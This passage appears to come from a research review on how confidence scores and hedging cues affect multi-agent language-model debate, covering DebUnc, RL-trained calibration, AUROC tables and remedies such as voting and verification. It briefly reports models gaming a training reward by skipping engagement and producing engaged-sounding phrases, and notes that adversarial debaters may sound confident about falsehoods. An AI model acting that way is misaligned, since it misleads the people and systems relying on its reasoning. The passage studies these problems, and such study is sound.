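One version put each agent's confidence in the prompt as a number from 1 to 10. The other changed the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. It multiplied the attention on each agent's answer by the inverse of that agent's uncertainty, then rescaled it to keep the total attention on the answers the same. The second version works only on models whose code a developer can modify.

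Yoffe and colleagues also included a perfect score, which was 10 for every right answer and 1 for every wrong one when they put it in the prompt. No real system could have this score, but it shows how much better measures of uncertainty could help. These are the average accuracies over the benchmarks, with 100 questions per benchmark and five runs:

| Score and how agents received it | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
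|---|---|---|
| No score | 53% | 63% |
| Token entropy, in the prompt | 54% | 63% |
| Token entropy, through attention | 55% | 64% |
| Perfect score, in the prompt | 57% | 67% |
| Perfect score, through attention | 67% | 72% |

Token entropy raised accuracy by two points at most. More surprisingly, putting the perfect score in the prompt raised it by only four points. That score in effect identified the right answer whenever one of the agents had found it, but the models often failed to use the information. Changing the models' attention worked much better, because it made them almost ignore wrong answers whenever a right one was available.

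These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may make better use of a confidence score in a prompt. The results compare DebUnc with ordinary debate, so they don't show whether it beats a vote on independent answers.

### Training agents to give and use scores

Zhu and colleagues argue that both earlier methods address only half of the problem, because a calibrated confidence score is useful only if the model receiving it can use it properly. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both to give calibrated scores and to use the scores they receive.

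To teach calibration, they set the reward to the logarithm of the stated confidence when the answer was right and the logarithm of one minus that confidence when it was wrong. Under this rule, a model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.61 on average if it states 70%, and 0.76 if it states 90%. In a second stage, they showed the models their peers' answers and confidence scores, and rewarded both correct revisions and calibrated scores.

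During this stage, the models started skipping the discussion of their peers' reasoning and scores and just gave a final answer. Zhu and colleagues responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". That reward encourages models to sound engaged, but not necessarily to consider what a peer has said.

They also tested a change that needs no training. Instead of starting with five random answers, the system generated ten and kept the five with the greatest variety, so that the right answer was more often among them. This table averages the results over six benchmarks:

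| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Varied answers, trained without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained with confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied answers, trained with confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Debate with trained confidence beat the majority vote by 1.3 points with Qwen and 2.5 with Llama. It was ahead on every benchmark except HellaSwag with Llama, where it was 0.1 points behind. The gains were among the largest on GPQA and ARC-Challenge, which weren't part of the training data.

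The majority vote was at a disadvantage because it used the untrained models and combined only five answers, while a five-round debate among five agents produces 25. A vote over 25 answers from the trained model would show whether the debate itself improves accuracy. The effect of confidence alone is clearest in the two rows that combine varied answers with training, where adding confidence raised accuracy by about two points on Qwen and one on Llama.

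### How much the scores reveal

Whether these methods help depends on how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a score that is no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score.

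| Score | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before debate | GPT-5.5 Chat | 0.535 |
| Stated confidence, after debate | GPT-5.5 Chat | 0.606 |
| Token entropy | Small open models in DebUnc | 0.627 |
| Stated confidence, untrained | Qwen2.5-7B / Llama-3.1-8B | 0.576 / 0.644 |
| Stated confidence, trained | Qwen2.5-7B / Llama-3.1-8B | 0.754 / 0.763 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Qwen2.5-7B / Llama-3.1-8B | 0.855 / 0.852 |

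The tasks differed, so small differences between rows don't mean much. The GPT-5.5 figures come from *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), in which three copies of the model judged whether evidence supported a claim. Judgements with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those between 0.6 and 0.7. Giving more weight to the most confident agents would probably have made the panel less accurate. An agent's confidence after debate correlated strongly with its confidence before debate (0.69) but barely with whether it was right (0.10).

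The best signal in the table, agreement among repeated answers, takes extra computation, which a developer could also spend on a larger vote.

AUROC can also make a score look more useful to debaters than it is. Debaters need a score that helps them judge which of two agents is right about the same question. A score that doesn't help with this can still get a higher AUROC if the model is less confident on hard questions and makes more mistakes on them. Lin and Hooi's comparison of two models that disagree directly measures how well a score identifies the right one, but the other studies don't report this.

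### When visible scores did not help

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* tested the effect of showing agents each other's confidence by itself. Each agent reported its confidence from 1 to 10, which its peers could see in one condition but not in the default setup. A majority vote decided the result in both conditions. Wu and colleagues found that visibility raised the share of players identified correctly by 2.3 percentage points and slightly increased agreement, but neither effect was statistically significant.

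The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about −1.0 to 5.6 points, so it includes both no effect and a gain as large as ConfMAD's. The choice of team also made a benefit less likely. Its three models differed in accuracy, but Wu and colleagues had rated all three as medium in average confidence, so the agents had little reason to trust the strongest model more than the weakest based on the scores. This is good evidence that showing raw scores doesn't reliably help, but weak evidence about the effect of showing calibrated ones.

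Token probabilities raise a different problem, because their meaning may depend on an agent's role. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-4o-mini discuss student essays. The Constructor argued for a range of scores, and the Auditor looked for weaknesses in that argument. GPT-5-mini then rated each agent's reasoning and flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence or contradictions.

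The Constructor's token probabilities detected these failures with an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.634 for the Auditor's. The Constructor's also correlated more strongly with the quality ratings, averaging 0.335 against 0.177. In the middle of a response, the Auditor's token probabilities were about 0.05 lower than the Constructor's. A system that compared the raw scores would therefore tend to discount the Auditor, perhaps only because criticism is less predictable than support. Calibrating each role separately could correct for that difference, but it couldn't make the Auditor's scores more informative.

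These figures measure agreement with another model's opinion of the reasoning, not with the truth. Keramati and colleagues planned to test on mathematics and factual questions too, but their results cover only essay scoring and one family of models. They also tried many summaries of the token probabilities and reported the strongest correlations, so the same measures would probably correlate less strongly on new essays.

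The role matters for stated confidence too, since models that have to defend opposite sides tend to be overconfident about winning.

### Hiding the cues instead

If the scores and phrases are unreliable, a developer could try to keep debaters from seeing them, most directly by removing markers such as "I am certain" and "I'm not sure" before passing a message on. A preliminary search found no test of this in a debate. The closest evidence comes from Fein and colleagues, who reduced reward models' bias against hedging by editing the models' internal activations.

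Ji tested two other ways of hiding information from a panel. Making the agents anonymous changed accuracy by no more than two points. Hiding the agents' responses from earlier rounds lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 78.8% on one benchmark. This removed their arguments along with any confidence cues, so the drop shows that hiding too much can reduce accuracy.

Removing confidence markers also removes honest expressions of doubt. In the signal detection example, hiding the markers would lower the invented judge's accuracy by about two points if firm wording were somewhat informative, but raise it by about 2.5 points if firm wording were uninformative and by about 15 points if every firm answer were wrong. Removal is therefore more attractive in adversarial debate, where a debater has a reason to sound sure of a falsehood, than among cooperative agents with calibrated confidence.

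Some hedges are part of the claim, as in the scientific papers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested, so removing them would change what a message asserts. A model that rewrites the messages could also add its own tone, so someone would have to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

Another option is to take a majority vote on the answers agents give before seeing each other's. Most debates already start by collecting these answers, and voting on them prevents confident peers from influencing anyone. Researchers have tested this more thoroughly than any other remedy, and Choi and colleagues' results suggest that it often matches or beats a full debate. But agents who vote on their first answers can't learn from each other's arguments. That would have hurt performance in Wu and colleagues' puzzles, and in Mansuri and colleagues' task, where each agent held only some of the clues.

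Agents can also record their answers before they debate and keep those answers in view. In Ni's experiment, this nearly eliminated the harm from a bare wrong claim but also made the model much less likely to accept a bare correct one.

A debate could instead count an answer only if its supporter provides something the others can check, such as a quotation, a calculation or an input on which a program fails. Checked quotations probably did much to protect the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates. Merely telling a model to verify is less dependable. Elasky and colleagues gave their judges that instruction but suspect the judges mostly copied the critic.

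Verification discards correct answers that nobody can demonstrate. In Pulford and colleagues' restaurant example, a rule that ignored unexplained preferences would discard what Ava knows and leave the two friends choosing at random. Verification could likewise discard a correct answer from a model that has learned an obscure fact but can't cite a source for it.

Developers can also hide confidence from the debaters and still use it to combine their answers. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment in which votes weighted by calibrated confidence did slightly better than unweighted votes or votes weighted by raw confidence. If the system records the scores before the debate, the debaters' tone can't influence them. The drawback is that an agent isn't shown when a peer is unusually confident, which might have led it to recheck its own answer.

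*Remember and Reweight* (2026) replaces self-reported confidence with a peer's past accuracy. It looks up how the peer performed when it gave similar responses in similar debates, and marks the new response as reliable if the earlier ones were usually right, so a peer can't earn that mark by sounding certain. But the method needs past debates with known answers, so it helps little with new kinds of questions. It may also discount a correct response from a peer with a poor record, even when that peer's confidence is justified.
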